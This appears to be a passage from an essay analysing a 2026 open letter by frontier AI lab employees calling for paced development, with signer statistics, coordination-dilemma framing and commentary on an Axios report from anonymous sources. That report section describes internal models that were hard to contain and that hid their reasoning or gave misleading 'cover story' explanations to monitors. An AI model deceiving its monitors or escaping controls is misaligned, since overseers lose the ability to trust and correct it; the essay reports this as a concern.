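Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026). Bloomberg reported it first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Employees could sign on the letter's website and keep their names off the public list. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied that list in *Pacing the Frontier* on launch day, when it had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. By the next day, the total had reached 1,224.

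The list doesn't show who approached whom, or who signed before knowing that others would. This matters because the first employee to sign such a letter risks far more than the thousandth. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the organizers concentrated on senior staff. Senior signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees had little to fear from signing it. Almost a quarter of the launch-day signers still stayed anonymous, though some may simply have disliked publicity.

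Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the signatures with employee counts from LinkedIn and found that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The 96 percent overall who didn't sign are weak evidence of disagreement. Many of them work in sales or support and may never have seen the letter, and others may have thought that a thousand names were enough.

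The signatures are better evidence of worry than of agreement about what to do. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signers disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that companies must coordinate to slow, while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether or when slowing down would be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's break-ins to human extinction. The blogger replies that the vagueness was deliberate, and that a blunter letter would have had fewer signers. I think Soares and the blogger are both right, because a mild statement attracts more signers but readers can infer less from each signature about how worried the signer is.

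John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In Thomas and Pinker's experiments, common knowledge made people more willing to attempt something that required a partner. The companies have a similar problem, since each says it can't slow down without the others. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer to stop together. In a volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, a company that knew nobody else would slow down would slow down itself.

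### After the letter

In September the sponsors of three state AI laws went further than the letter and called on the companies to set up a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, without waiting for the federal government (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, which Altman praised. President Trump has called the threats to humanity a "hoax", according to *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026). In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, calling the company a public nuisance. The break-in could have prompted much of this, so it's hard to say how much the letter achieved.

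Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was among the launch-day signers of the joint letter. He evidently still felt pressure to speak alone, because in September he posted the public warning about companies racing toward superintelligence.

### Two dozen unnamed sources

The Axios report of November 24, 2026, is more alarming than the letter but harder to evaluate. Mills cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Mills also wrote that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave misleading "cover story" explanations to the people monitoring them. Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

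An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when doing so has drawbacks. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that its employees were worried.

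The report may have corrected some pluralistic ignorance, because privately worried employees could now read that others felt the same. But the number of sources is a poor guide to how many people share the worry, because a reporter looking for worried people will mostly talk to them, even if they are rare. The two companies had about 16,000 employees in July, according to the LinkedIn counts. Twenty-five sources could come from a group of 50 worried people or a group of 8,000. Some of the sources also worked outside the two companies.

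Readers also can't tell how independent the accounts are. The sources may each have seen a different test go wrong, or they may all have heard about the same one. Similar fears arose at two rival companies, so a single faulty test is an unlikely explanation. But the fears may still not be independent, because both companies train models by similar methods and their researchers read each other's work.

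A public alarm can also become stronger as people repeat it. Mills wrote that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety. In a summary published the same day, Farrell wrote that many of the sources called executives out of touch "as they put profit first", which turned a fear about the future into a statement about the present. The sources were anonymous, so they could hardly correct it publicly.

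By November, nobody needed to volunteer to give the general warning, because Anthropic's alignment lead had already written in September that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Someone still has to report the details, such as which model escaped which controls and who approved the next step. These details are also the most likely to identify the source and get them fired, and some could be information hazards. Employees may therefore find it easy to voice general worry while each leaves the specific report to somebody else, though the Axios story doesn't show whether this is happening.

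### Warnings nobody hears about

People know about all four cases because somebody spoke, sued or leaked. If ten employees each wait for another to speak up, and the danger passes, they leave no memo or lawsuit to study. So the lack of a clear volunteer's dilemma among these cases is very weak evidence that AI insiders rarely wait for one another to report a danger.

Successful warnings can be just as hard to see. An employee tells a manager about an open permission, the manager closes it, and neither has any reason to call a reporter. Nobody has a reason to call one about a false alarm that a safety team quickly rejects, either. Because the public record leaves out both, it can't show what share of warnings are right, or how often companies punish the people who give them. All four cases involve OpenAI, but it also attracts more lawsuits and press attention than most of its rivals, so the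 cases are a poor basis for comparing companies.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may be the best chance of learning more. If the court lets them proceed, the plaintiffs will normally be able to demand internal messages and question staff under oath. That could show what the investigators recommended in June 2025, and whether any of them later considered calling the police on their own. Those records may stay private if the court dismisses the lawsuits.
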